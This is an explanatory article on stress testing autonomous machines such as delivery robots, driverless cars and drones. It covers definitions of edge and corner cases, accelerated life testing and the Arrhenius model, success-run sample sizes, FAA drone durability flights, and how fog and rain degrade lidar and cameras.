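# Stress testing autonomous machines: extreme conditions, constructed corner cases and what passing them shows

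## What a stress test of an autonomous machine is

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person steering each action. Driverless cars are the best-known examples, and drones and delivery robots are others. In a stress test, engineers try to make the machine fail by putting it in conditions harder than those of ordinary use. They may freeze the machine, shake it or drive it into fog. They may also test only the software, by giving it false readings or a simulated emergency.

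In ordinary software engineering the term is narrower. The joint vocabulary of three standards bodies, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017), defines stress testing as a check on performance when the load rises above the specified capacity, as it might for a shop's website on the first morning of a sale, or when resources fall below the specified minimum. Roboticists use the term for bad inputs as well as heavy loads. *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, from NREC, a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, presents ASTAA, a tool that feeds abnormal inputs into a machine's software until the software behaves unsafely.

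### From sensor to motor

A knee-high delivery robot carrying groceries along the pavement has to cross a wet road at dusk. It repeats the same loop many times a second. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this loop is usually divided in driverless cars, and a robot of this kind can be divided the same way. A sensing module collects raw data from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A perception and localization module finds the cars and people in that data and works out the robot's own position. A planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into commands for the motors and brakes. As the robot moves, its camera's view changes, and the loop starts again.

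The modules are often separate programs that send one another messages, which are small packets of named values. Twenty times a second, the program that reads the wheel sensors might send a time and a speed, such as 1.4 metres per second, and the planner uses that speed to work out how long the crossing will take. If the speed is wrong, the planner uses it anyway, unless somebody wrote a check for it. Messages are convenient for testing because a tester can alter one without touching the wheels.

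Some developers use an end-to-end design, which replaces most of this chain with a single neural network that maps sensor data directly to driving actions. Of the 100 people Liao and colleagues surveyed, 80 worked on modular systems and 20 on end-to-end ones. End-to-end systems have fewer internal messages for a tester to alter or inspect, and none of those 20 people reported tests with full access to the system's inner workings.

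Before a test, someone has to decide what is being tested, which is called the system under test. It may be one camera, the planner, the whole robot, or the robot together with the staff who assist it remotely. The choice determines which failures the test can catch. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a robotaxi in Austin that drove past a stopped school bus on January 12, 2026, after a remote assistant in Michigan answered "no" when asked whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. A test of the car's software alone could not have caught the assistant's mistake.

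A machine's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker says it can handle. For the robot, this might be pavements and marked crossings in one city, temperatures from −10 to 40 °C, and any rain short of a downpour. The machine's operational profile describes how often it will meet different conditions within that domain. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, calls an operational profile a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". For example, the robot's profile might record that 70% of its crossings happen on dry roads in daylight and 4% on wet roads at dusk.

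Finally, someone or something has to judge the result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Some oracles are trivial, such as counting any crash of the program as a failure. Others need a written rule, such as a minimum distance from any moving cyclist. If no automatic rule is good enough, a person judges the result.

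Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. One practitioner told Liao and colleagues about a car that kept its collision rate low by braking hard often, which makes other drivers more likely to hit it from behind. An oracle that counts only the car's collisions during the test would pass that car, so it is unsound. A rule against all hard braking would be incomplete, because it would fail a car for a justified emergency stop.

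### Can it fail, and how often will it fail?

Testers can also sample ordinary use without changing the conditions. In this kind of representative test, engineers draw crossings at random in the proportions of the operational profile, run them, and count failures. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls this operational testing, in which the tester waits for failures to surface. It classes stress testing as "debug testing", in which the tester looks for defects so that programmers can remove them.

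A stress test is meant to find out whether the machine can fail, and one failure is enough to show that it can, whereas a representative test is meant to estimate how often it will fail, which requires counting failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) likewise treats finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate tasks.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the robot has two defects. The first appears when salty spray coats the lens and a street lamp stands directly ahead, which happens on one crossing in ten million. The second appears at a certain kind of damp kerb, on one crossing in 2,000. In 10,000 representative crossings, the engineers should meet the kerb defect about five times and have roughly one chance in a thousand of meeting the spray defect at all. If they then run 500 stress tests with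 salt water and bright lamps, they might see 40 failures, all from the spray defect. It would be a serious mistake to report the resulting 8% as the robot's failure rate, because the spray defect's true rate in use is 800,000 times lower. If the engineers repair only that defect, the robot will fail in service almost exactly as often as before, because the kerb defect causes nearly all of its failures.

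Frankl and colleagues proved results of this sort for simple mathematical models of programs. For some programs, the method that finds failures most readily does not produce the most reliable software, because the failures it finds rarely happen in use. Other cases favour debug testing, which does well when the testers guess correctly where the defects are. They concluded that there is no simple answer.

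They acknowledge, though, that their measure weighs a defect only by how often it causes failure, without regard to the harm. If the kerb defect leaves the robot stuck on the pavement while the spray defect sends it under a bus, the 500 salt-water tests were worth running. The main reason to stress test a machine that can hurt people is that the worst events may be too rare to occur even once in an affordable representative test.

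### Four stress tests of one robot

Stress tests of machines are broadly either physical, changing the real world around the machine, or algorithmic, changing the data or simulated scenario that its software receives. According to NREC, the standardized tests for unmanned vehicles concentrate on physical characteristics such as mobility, endurance and operating temperature range, and the software had no equally rigorous test.

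Engineers first run a physical stress test, with no traffic, on the whole robot in a cold chamber. They lower the temperature to −20 °C, wait until the battery and gearbox are as cold as the air, and command the robot to drive on rollers for as long as a crossing takes. The robot passes if the battery voltage stays above a limit, the wheels reach the commanded speed, and the computer does not restart.

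Next they spray water on the camera while a dummy on a bicycle passes in front. The system under test is now the camera plus the perception software, and the oracle requires the software to report the bicycle before it comes within, say, eight metres. The test is physical because the water is real, even if the part that fails turns out to be software. (A tester could also draw artificial drops onto recorded video. That would be an algorithmic stress test aimed at the same weakness.)

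The robot can stay on a workbench for the third test. Its top speed is 1.7 metres per second, but a tester intercepts the speed message and changes the value to 400. Engineers call this fault injection, which means deliberately inserting wrong values, delays or failures into a running system. At 400 metres per second, the robot would cross a ten-metre road in a fortieth of a second, so a planner that doesn't check the value would accept almost any gap in the traffic. To pass, the planner must reject the value and keep the robot at the kerb.

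The fourth test takes place in a simulator. A cyclist approaches on the wet road and swerves around a puddle into the robot's path. The tester, or more often a search program, varies the moment of the swerve, its angle and the grip of the road until the robot breaks a stated requirement, such as never touching a cyclist. This kind of search is called falsification. Unlike the speed of 400, everything in the scenario could happen. Here the difficult part is the oracle. A cyclist who swerves a fifth of a second before the paths cross will hit any robot, so a fair oracle must excuse collisions that no robot could have prevented.

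None of the four tests produces a failure rate, because nobody drew the cases from the operational profile. Passing the four tests separately also does not show that the machine can handle their conditions in combination. For example, a lens that has just come out of the cold may mist over just as the cyclist swerves, and none of the tests included that combination.

### Corner cases, edge cases, rare cases and out-of-sample cases

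Engineers have several names for a combination like that one, and they use them inconsistently. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) draw the clearest distinction in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, where they describe corner cases as "combinations of normal operational parameters". Their example is an iced-over road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers should expect each of these conditions, and only the combination may be rare.

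The term "corner case" suggests a box in which each condition is an axis with a lower and an upper limit, and the hardest combinations of permitted conditions lie at the corners. A box with 10 axes has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, and one with 20 axes has more than a million. Koopman, Kane and Black suggest testing essentially all corner cases, as budgets allow, to find the troublesome ones, but the number of corners grows so quickly that a budget soon can't cover them all.

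The same authors define an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention before the machine can deal with it reasonably and safely. "Rare" is relative to the size of the fleet. Something that happens on one crossing in a million will happen about every ten days to a company whose 1,000 robots each make 100 crossings a day. Edge cases can also affect many machines at once. The authors mention blizzards, which strike many vehicles in one area, and Halloween, when pedestrians everywhere look odd.

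So a corner case is not always an edge case. If the machine handles the icy road, the low sun and the traffic without special design work, the situation is only a corner case. It is also an edge case if it is infrequent and the combination produces some new effect. An edge case need not be a corner case either. The paper's example is a light haze that is unremarkable to a human driver but makes the perception software fail.

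The other two terms are simpler. A rare case is one with a low frequency in the operational profile, whether or not it gives the machine any trouble. An out-of-sample case is one that played no part in building, training, tuning or repairing the system. That is a fact about the case's history, and it can be as ordinary as any other crossing. Several cases at the robot's crossing fit more than one of the four terms:

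| Case | Corner case | Edge case | Rare case | Out-of-sample case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road, dusk and heavy traffic, which the robot handles with no special design | Yes | No | Perhaps | Only if developers never used it |
| The same mix, but on rare occasions headlights reflected in the water look like a second cyclist to the software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if developers never used it |
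| Light haze that defeats the perception software | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| A new recording of a dry crossing at noon | No | No | No | Yes |
| The swerving cyclist on a wet road at dusk, after engineers used the case to repair the planner | Yes | No longer | Yes | No |

The last row follows from a remark by Koopman, Kane and Black that an edge case is no longer an edge case once someone has found and handled it. Haze fits poorly with their definition, which begins with rarity, because haze is not rare in most places.

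Koopman has since changed the definition. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* counts as an edge case anything that is under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. If the data contains many dry roads and many wet ones, the machine may mishandle a damp road, which lies between the two groups, or a flooded or frozen road, which lies far outside both. This definition covers the haze, and it suits a robot in a rainy city, where damp roads are common. But the essay also holds that any mistake by an autonomous vehicle without an equipment defect is by definition the result of an edge case. That seems too broad, because a term that covers every such mistake cannot help to explain any of them. A planner that accepts 400 metres per second may contain no machine learning, and the fault may simply be a line of code that a programmer forgot to write. The 2019 version,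 which allows for faults in requirements, design or implementation, fits the robot on the workbench better.

Others distinguish edge cases from corner cases by the number of values involved. The British Standards Institution (BSI) vocabulary defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value, such as an exceptionally cold night (*Edge case*, 2022), and a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more values (*Corner case*, 2020). Under these definitions, the reflected headlights would be only a corner case, whereas Koopman, Kane and Black would call them both an edge case and a corner case. BSI's first corner case entry, from January 2020, was close to theirs. It required each value to be within the system's capabilities and only the combination to be a challenge. BSI had replaced it by June. In *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues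 (2024) report a similar distinction between one parameter and several, but find no unified definition of "edge case". Their survey covers both kinds because the literature so often swaps the two names. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) also notes that many papers treat the terms as synonyms. In the trade press, "edge case" mostly means a strange sight. The head of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, for example, described a pedestrian carrying a disco ball to Tech Brew (2026).

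A corner case can also be defined mathematically. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025), a new observation is a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where x is what the sensor recorded, y is its correct label, and P is the probability distribution of the training data. The paper distinguishes unfamiliar objects in a familiar scene from familiar objects in a scene that looks unfamiliar overall, for example because of fog. Its criticism of lists of examples is fair, because an earlier paper classed a traffic jam as an anomaly even though the most automated cars then on sale from BMW and Daimler drove themselves only in traffic jams.

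On this definition, a corner case stops being one as soon as developers train on it, so the term means nearly the same as "out-of-sample". The new recording of a dry noon crossing shows the difference. It is out-of-sample but not a corner case, because the training data is full of crossings just like it and P is therefore well above zero. The definition also has trouble with the swerving cyclist, because each camera frame may look ordinary and the danger lies in what the cyclist does next. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with children who may step out from behind parked cars, and leave such cases to future work.

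These differences affect how to read the December 2025 survey by Liao and colleagues, in which testers' top complaint was too little variety in corner cases. The researchers sent 5,200 emails, received 206 responses, kept 90 and added 10 from a pilot round. Of the 100 participants, 59% worked at research institutes. The much-quoted figure of 58.9% is the share of answers to open-ended follow-up questions that raised the complaint (43 of 73). The follow-up stage had 27 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once. The figure is decent evidence that the complaint is common among testers who answered the follow-up questions, both in companies (53% of those who raised it) and in research institutes, but it does not show that 59% of all testers agree.

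Liao and colleagues define corner cases as extreme or rare scenarios in which the system may make wrong decisions, so a shortage of corner cases, as they use the term, is partly a shortage of different ways to make the machine fail. Respondents, however, asked for combinations of conditions. One wanted a scenario in which a car travelling at high speed in heavy fog at night meets a black animal, and another wanted pedestrians suddenly crossing in a blizzard. Whether the blizzard belongs in a test set depends on the operational design domain, since a company that takes its robots off the street in snow has little use for that test.

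## Stressing the hardware: heat, cold, vibration and wear

A company that takes its robots off the street in snow still needs them to start on a dry morning at −10 °C, and to keep starting after three years of kerbs, road salt and daily charging. Engineers check this with physical stress tests, some designed to break the machine within hours and others to age it faster than ordinary use would.

### Chambers, shakers and sprays

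Engineers test a robot in heat and cold inside an environmental chamber, an insulated box with a heater and a refrigerator. A battery or a gearbox can take hours to reach the temperature of the air inside. Cold thickens the grease and lowers the voltage the battery can deliver. Heat softens plastic and makes processors slow down to avoid damage. In a temperature-shock test, engineers move the robot quickly between hot and cold air, which makes metal, plastic and solder expand or shrink by different amounts and pull on one another.

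A shaker table is a platform on top of an electric or hydraulic actuator. Engineers first shake the robot at one frequency at a time to find any at which a bracket or circuit board swings much further than the table. Then they shake it at many frequencies at once, ideally in the proportions they measured on a robot crossing real pavements.

A salt-fog cabinet fills with a fine mist of salt water, often with dry periods in between, because corrosion continues as the salt dries. In a dust chamber, a fan blows powder at the machine for hours so that it works its way into bearings and connectors. For a water-jet test, a technician aims a nozzle at the seams from a set distance for a set time, then opens the case and looks for water. (Water on a lens can also blind a camera without damaging it, which calls for a different kind of test.)

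The best-known collection of such methods is MIL-STD-810, the Department of Defense's *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests*. The current edition, revision H with Change 1 (2022), runs to 1,107 pages. The standard describes how to tailor tests to the conditions a particular product will meet, and imposes no design or test specifications. Because it has no single pass mark, the common advertising claim "tested to MIL-STD-810" means little unless the manufacturer also states the method, level and duration.

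IEC 60068, an international series of standards for electrical products, is likewise a collection of tests to choose from, with separate parts for cold, dry heat, vibration, salt mist and other conditions. ISO 16750 covers electrical and electronic equipment in road vehicles and sets test levels according to where the equipment is mounted. A driverless car's computer is exposed to milder temperatures in the cabin than beside an engine.

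### Surviving a level, predicting a lifetime, finding the weakest part

Engineers use the same chamber for three different purposes. One is the qualification test, in which they fix the level, the duration and the pass mark in advance. The delivery robot's cold-chamber test at −20 °C was a qualification test, with ten degrees of margin below the coldest weather in its operational design domain. A pass shows that one robot survived that level once. It doesn't show whether the robot would have failed at −21 °C or kept working down to −60 °C.

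An accelerated life test is meant to predict how long a product will last. Engineers run units at higher stress levels than they will meet in use, record when each one fails, and fit a model that extends the results to normal conditions (Escobar and Meeker, 2006, *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*).

The simplest way to shorten a wear test is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about 10 months. This works only if the bearing lasts for the same number of loads at either pace. A toaster needs time to cool between slices, or the test will measure heat buildup instead of wear. Heat may also build up in the motors of a delivery robot that runs on rollers around the clock.

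Engineers use a highly accelerated life test (HALT) to find weak parts. For example, they might cool a robot in steps of ten degrees until a connector cracks at −50 °C. They find out why, fit a better connector and continue until something else breaks. They do the same with heat, then vibration, then both together.

Despite its name, HALT gives no estimate of life. Each robot spends only a short time at each step and carries damage from all the earlier ones, so the test doesn't show how long a robot would last at any steady level. The result is a temperature or a vibration level, and converting it into years would take a model that the test doesn't supply. Engineers also change the design during the test, so the early failures come from a version the company won't sell. Because of these design changes, Escobar and Meeker call it "very risky" to predict performance in normal use from such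 data.

### Forecasting years from weeks in an oven

Many slow failures are chemical. Glue weakens, insulation turns brittle and metal corrodes, and most of these reactions run faster when they are hot. In the late 1800s the chemist Svante Arrhenius found a formula for how much faster:

R(T) = γ₀ exp(−Ea / kT)

R is the reaction rate, and T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). γ₀ is a constant for the material, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy, roughly the energy molecules need to react. The higher it is, the more steeply the rate rises with temperature.

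Now assume that a part fails once the reaction has gone a certain distance. Doubling the rate then halves the time to failure, so life in use divided by life in the test equals the rate in the test divided by the rate in use. This ratio is the acceleration factor, AF. The constant γ₀ cancels, which leaves

AF = R(Tstress) / R(Tuse) = exp[(Ea/k)(1/Tuse − 1/Tstress)]

If a circuit board runs at 40 °C (313.15 K) in the robot and at 105 °C (378.15 K) in the oven, the reciprocals of the two kelvin temperatures differ by 0.000549. Dividing by Boltzmann's constant, k, gives 6.37 per electronvolt. The Arrhenius acceleration factor is then exp(4.46), or about 86, for an activation energy of 0.7 eV, and exp(3.19), or about 24, for 0.5 eV.

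1,000 hours in the oven, about six weeks, represent either almost ten years of continuous running at 40 °C or a little under three, depending only on the assumed activation energy. A spread like this is realistic. For a glued electrical component designed for 50 °C, Escobar and Meeker report that experience put the activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV, which gives an acceleration factor between 12.9 and 46.4 for a test at 120 °C.

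Engineers can narrow the range by testing at several temperatures and estimating the activation energy from the failures. Escobar and Meeker describe an electronic device that normally operated at 10 °C, whose maker wanted to know whether it would meet its failure-rate target through 10,000 and 30,000 hours. The results were:

| Test temperature | Units tested | Units that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 | 0 |
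| 40 °C | 100 | 10 |
| 60 °C | 20 | 9 |
| 80 °C | 15 | 14 |

Every failure came from a unit that was at least 30 degrees hotter than in normal use. The forecast for 10 °C therefore depends on the trend between 40 and 80 °C continuing unchanged below 40 °C, and the 30 survivors at 10 °C are weak evidence that it does. Escobar and Meeker say this is typical, and that test data usually reveal only the most serious errors in a model. They also quote a reliability engineer, R. A. Evans, who considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but thought much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination". By that standard, the factors of 86 and 24 are both suspect.

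### Failures that heat invents and failures that it misses

Some failures happen only under extreme conditions and reveal little about how a part ages in normal use. Melting a plastic at 130 °C, for example, reveals little about how it ages at 40 °C. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two electric currents. In the harshest combination, 130 °C and 40 milliamps, the diodes began to fail in a new way. When engineers included those results in the model, it predicted physically impossible lifetimes for normal use, so the analysts had to exclude the results.

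HALT produces many failures of this kind because the engineers keep going until something breaks. They then have to decide whether each failure could happen in service. Escobar and Meeker cite a manufacturer that made a costly effort to remove a failure that would never have occurred in use. The opposite mistake wastes the test, as when engineers dismiss a cracked connector as an artefact of −50 °C but the same crack would have appeared after three winters at −10 °C.

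The opposite problem is a failure that matters in service but that heat barely speeds up. Suppose the robot's circuit board has a glued joint that lasts 1,000 hours at 105 °C, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, and a rubber seal that lasts 3,000 hours at the same temperature, with an activation energy of only 0.3 eV. The glue always fails first in the oven, so the engineers may never see a seal fail. They correctly forecast that the glue will last nearly ten years at 40 °C. But the acceleration factor for the seal is only about 6.8, so at 40 °C the seal fails after some 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years.

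Other failures come from changes in temperature. Every time the robot leaves a warm depot on a freezing morning, its solder joints flex a little, and an oven that stays at 105 °C for six weeks never flexes them at all. Engineers need a different test for this, in which the temperature goes up and down, and a different formula. The usual one is the Coffin–Manson relationship, which gives the number of cycles to failure as

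N = δ / (ΔT)^β

where ΔT is the size of the temperature swing, and δ and β depend on the material and the test set-up. The acceleration factor is the swing in the test divided by the swing in use, raised to the power β. According to Escobar and Meeker, β is about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic around computer chips. If the robot's daily swing is 30 degrees and the test uses 90, one test cycle counts for 3² = 9 days of wear on the metal but 3⁵ = 243 days on the plastic. Here too the forecast depends on knowing which part will fail.

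Heat can even prolong a product's life. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* cites plasma-filled bulbs, which are harmed more by low temperatures than by high ones. An engineer who tested them only in a hot oven would overestimate how long they last in the cold.

### How many have to pass

Besides estimating how long a part will last, a manufacturer may want to claim that a given share of its robots will survive some test, such as ten hours on the shaker table, after trying it on a limited number of them.

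Suppose each robot survives with probability R, independently of the others. The chance that all n robots survive is then Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, engineers choose n large enough that a batch with reliability R or worse would have at most a 1 − C chance of passing without a failure. Setting Rⁿ = 1 − C and solving for n gives the success-run formula:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

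Showing 99% reliability at 95% confidence requires testing 299 robots without a failure (n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up). If one robot fails, the sample has to grow to 473, with no second failure, to support the same claim. Showing 99.9% reliability requires testing 2,995 robots without a failure. Few companies will run vibration tests on that many delivery robots, which is one reason such tests are more common for connectors than for whole machines.

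The 99% applies only to the test the engineers ran. They can't extend the result of a ten-hour vibration test to an eleventh hour without a model of how the damage builds up. If they use an oven to compress ten years of aging into six weeks, the claim also depends on the acceleration factor. The same 299 passes support a claim about less than three years if the engineers assumed an activation energy of 0.7 eV and the true value is 0.5 eV. The tested robots also have to resemble the ones customers will buy, and 299 hand-built prototypes may differ from them.

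Testing for longer can partly make up for a small sample. Aerospace Testing International reports that General Atomics put an airframe of its large MQ-9B drone through 120,000 operating hours of simulated wear, or three lifetimes of about 40,000 hours each, between December 2022 and October 2025. That period contains fewer than 26,000 hours, so the rig must have applied the loads at least four and a half times as fast as flying would. One airframe surviving one lifetime is weak evidence about the rest of the fleet, but surviving three is much stronger evidence if metal fatigue is what will eventually end the airframe's life and the simulated loads resemble the real ones.

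### Durability and reliability flights for drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a process for low-risk drones, called durability and reliability testing, that relies mainly on flying the complete machine. The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* lists a dozen models for which the agency has published criteria for this process, including drones from Wing, Zipline and Matternet. According to Matternet, its M2 was cleared to start the test flights in May 2020 (Matternet, 2020) and in September 2022 became the first non-military drone to receive a US type certificate (Matternet, 2022).

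The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the Amazon MK27-2, an 89-pound delivery drone, require the maker to fly a mix of routes that represents the intended service. The maker must also fly the most adverse combinations of weight, balance, wind, air temperature, battery capacity and other conditions, which are corner cases in the sense of Koopman, Kane and Black. The test drones must undergo the roughest handling and shipping that the maker will allow in service, and get no more maintenance than the manual prescribes. Once a drone has started the programme, the maker must report all of its flights, including those that go badly.

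A drone fails if it loses control, leaves its permitted area, cannot complete its flight as planned, or makes an emergency landing outside the recovery area. During public consultation, one commenter asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, and the FAA replied that no percentage was. A drone industry group asked the FAA not to restart the count of flight hours automatically after one failure if the maker could find the cause and prove a fix. The FAA answered that it wanted to see flight hours accumulated successfully and did not intend to make analysis part of the process.

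The criteria set no fixed number of hours. The minimum depends on the operation and is lower for farm work in the countryside than for deliveries in a city. *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), from the standards body ASTM, gives more detail and follows the FAA's method as it stood that year. The maker needs at least three aircraft. It must make at least three flights at the highest temperature it wants approved, three at the lowest, and three at 105% of the maximum take-off weight. At least one flight must be in wind that reaches the drone's stated limit. The maker also causes failures deliberately, for example by disabling a motor at a critical moment, or by cutting the control link during take-off and again during landing.

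By the success-run formula, three successful flights at the coldest temperature demonstrate a reliability of only 37% at 95% confidence, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. Three flights can expose a gross defect, such as a battery that fails in the cold, but only the accumulated hours can support a claim that failures are rare.

Amazon has published such hours for a later model, the MK30, to which the MK27-2 criteria do not automatically apply. Its engineers submerged spinning motors in water and sprayed the drone from different angles and at different pressures. According to Amazon, the MK30 made more than 6,300 flights lasting 1,070 hours in total, first on a tether, then in a cage and finally outdoors, and the campaign ended with 360 hours of FAA certification flights in Oregon. (Another page from Amazon gives 5,166 flights and 908 hours, and does not explain the difference.)

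If no disqualifying failure occurred in those 360 hours, the success-run formula gives a reliability of at least about 99.2% per hour at 95% confidence. The certification flights alone could therefore not rule out a failure rate of one every 120 hours, or roughly one in 700 flights of average length. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take many more hours of flight.

Amazon's MK30 drone began deliveries near Phoenix, Arizona, in November 2024. Amazon had designed the drone for the dust expected there, but discovered in service that dust could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, make the drone misjudge its height. Amazon says this never caused a safety event in service. It paused the whole fleet while it made changes. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that on March 12, 2025, the FAA approved a new test plan to validate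 numerous software updates, some of them to the altitude sensing. The ordinary dust test, in which engineers blow dust at a drone, clean it and check that it still works, will find worn bearings and blocked connectors but miss a sensor that gives wrong readings only while dust is in the air.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Drone makers have a regulator that decides what counts as a failure, but makers of humanoid robots have much less guidance. Atharv Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid company Figure AI, wrote in *We know how to build smarter robots* (June 2026) that anyone could buy a humanoid for $14,000 without a safety certification or a standard test protocol behind it. The article mistakenly says that the first international safety standard for two-legged robots, ISO 25785-1, came out in May 2025. ISO's *Robotics* page for the standard still listed it as a committee draft under review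 in mid-2026, and DIN, the German standards body, says the project to adopt it in Europe began in January 2026.

The draft covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that have to balance actively and could become unstable without power. Some hardware failures are therefore more dangerous in these robots than in other machines. If a cold battery cuts out, a four-wheeled delivery robot stops, but a humanoid may fall on someone next to it. A cold-chamber test for a humanoid therefore needs a stricter pass criterion than the computer not restarting, and ideally testers should cut the power while the robot is carrying a load.

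The draft will not define that test. It excludes homes and other non-industrial places, and it does not cover hazards from extreme climates, freezers, or corrosive or potentially explosive surroundings. Manufacturers can borrow methods from MIL-STD-810 or IEC 60068, but they have to set the test levels themselves. A company selling a humanoid for frozen-food warehouses, for example, still has to choose the temperature, the duration and the pass mark.

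## Stressing the sensors: rain, fog, glare and standing water

Weather often leaves an autonomous machine's parts intact but makes its sensors deliver less information, or wrong information, which the software still has to act on. For example, a robot can come out of a cold chamber with every part working but be unable to see because frost has formed on its lens. The oracle in a weather test therefore has to check what the machine perceives and does, as well as whether it still runs.

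### What weather does to cameras, lidar and radar

A camera records light from the scene. Lidar times the echoes of its laser pulses, which are usually infrared, and radar does much the same with radio waves. Car radars use a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so their waves pass through fog almost undisturbed. The light that cameras and lidar detect has a wavelength far smaller than a droplet, and the droplets scatter it in all directions. However, radar produces a coarse picture, in which a pedestrian may be hard to separate from the parked car next to them.

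| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Distant objects fade to grey | Signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back | Little effect |
| Rain | Drops on the lens bend and blur the image | Some false points; water on the cover weakens the beam | Heavy rain weakens the signal, as does a film of water on the cover |
| Snow | Flakes hide the scene and settled snow hides lane markings | Flakes show up as points in mid-air | Little effect from dry flakes, more from wet snow on the cover |
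| Low sun | Glare swamps part of the image | Sunlight adds noise | No effect |
| Dirt | Hides part of the view | Weakens or blocks some beams | Little effect unless thick or wet |
| Standing water | Mirrors the sky and hides the depth | Most of the beam bounces away | Most of the signal bounces away |

Standing water is a problem because it reflects more light at shallow angles. Calm water reflects about 2% of the light that hits it from directly above. But when a lidar two metres above the road points at a puddle 30 metres ahead, the beam meets the surface at less than four degrees, and about two-thirds of the light reflects onward, away from the sensor. The lidar gets little or nothing back, the camera records reflected sky where the road should be, and neither measures the water's depth.

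Missing data is most dangerous when the software mistakes it for an empty road. A lidar receives no echo from open space or from a car hidden by fog. Extra data also causes problems. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) notes that a lidar in rain can report the positions of raindrops to the navigation system, which then has to tell them apart from solid objects.

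### How far a lidar sees in fog

Engineers describe the density of fog by its visibility, often defined as the distance at which the contrast of a black object against the sky has fallen to 2%. Contrast falls exponentially with distance. If α is the attenuation per metre and V is the visibility in metres, then

exp(−αV) = 0.02, so α = −ln(0.02) / V ≈ 3.91 / V

Fog with a visibility of 50 metres has an attenuation coefficient α of about 0.078 per metre. Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so a target at distance R returns exp(−2αR) of the signal it would return in clear air. For a target 30 metres away, this is exp(−4.7), or about 0.9%.

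Whether 0.9% is enough depends on how much signal the lidar had to spare. In clear air, the echo from a surface that catches the whole beam weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a lidar can just detect a parked car at 200 metres in clear air. At 30 metres, the clear-air echo is about 44 times as strong as it needs to be, since (200/30)² ≈ 44. The fog leaves 0.9% of that, or about 0.4 times the necessary strength, so the lidar misses the car.

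The lidar's range for this target has fallen from 200 metres to about 26. A vehicle that starts braking half a second after detecting an obstacle and decelerates at 6 m/s² can stop within 26 metres only if it was travelling at about 54 km/h or less.

The World Meteorological Organization uses a threshold of 5% instead of 2%, so a visibility of 50 metres means an attenuation of only 0.060 per metre. About 2.7% of the signal survives, which is 1.2 times the minimum needed for detection, and the lidar detects the car. The same lidar could therefore pass the 30-metre test in one fog and fail it in another, even though both have "50 metres visibility", so a test report should state which definition the engineers used.

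The calculation assumes that fog weakens infrared light as much as visible light. It also leaves out the light that nearby droplets scatter back into the sensor, which can hide a weak echo and make the real range shorter than calculated.

Restoring the lost signal from 30 metres would take about 110 times the laser power, which eye-safety limits would usually rule out, so researchers are trying to make better use of the weak echoes. *Fog-FWL* (2026) is a dataset for recovering objects hidden by fog. It was made with full-waveform lidar, which records the full rise and fall of the returning signal instead of only its peaks.

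Rain weakens a lidar beam much less than dense fog does. The International Telecommunication Union's formulas for light beams in rain give an attenuation of roughly 0.004 per metre for a downpour of 50 millimetres an hour, which would leave nearly 80% of the signal from the target at 30 metres. Water that collects on the sensor's cover can matter more than the drops in the air.

### Making rain and fog to order

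For a fog test, engineers usually put the sensor at one end of a long chamber and targets at measured distances from it. They record a baseline in clear air, fill the chamber with droplets from fine nozzles, and keep recording as the fog thins. An instrument measures visibility throughout, so one session provides recordings at a range of known fog densities. Rain tests use sprinklers or nozzles, indoors or above a track.

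CARISSMA, a vehicle-safety research centre in Germany, has an outdoor track with mobile sprinklers. The researchers behind *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), a dataset meant to help software remove rain from lidar data, used recordings from four types of automotive sensor there, with targets 10 to 112 metres away. They measured the size of the drops as well as the amount of rain, and compared both with real rain and with a standard theoretical distribution of drop sizes. The sprinklers could produce three intensities, but the heavier the rain, the shorter the stretch of track they could cover:

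| Stated intensity | Longest stretch of rain | Mean intensity measured by the ROADVIEW project | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm/h | 112 m | 8.7 mm/h | 13% |
| 25 mm/h | 56 m | 17.4 mm/h | 30% |
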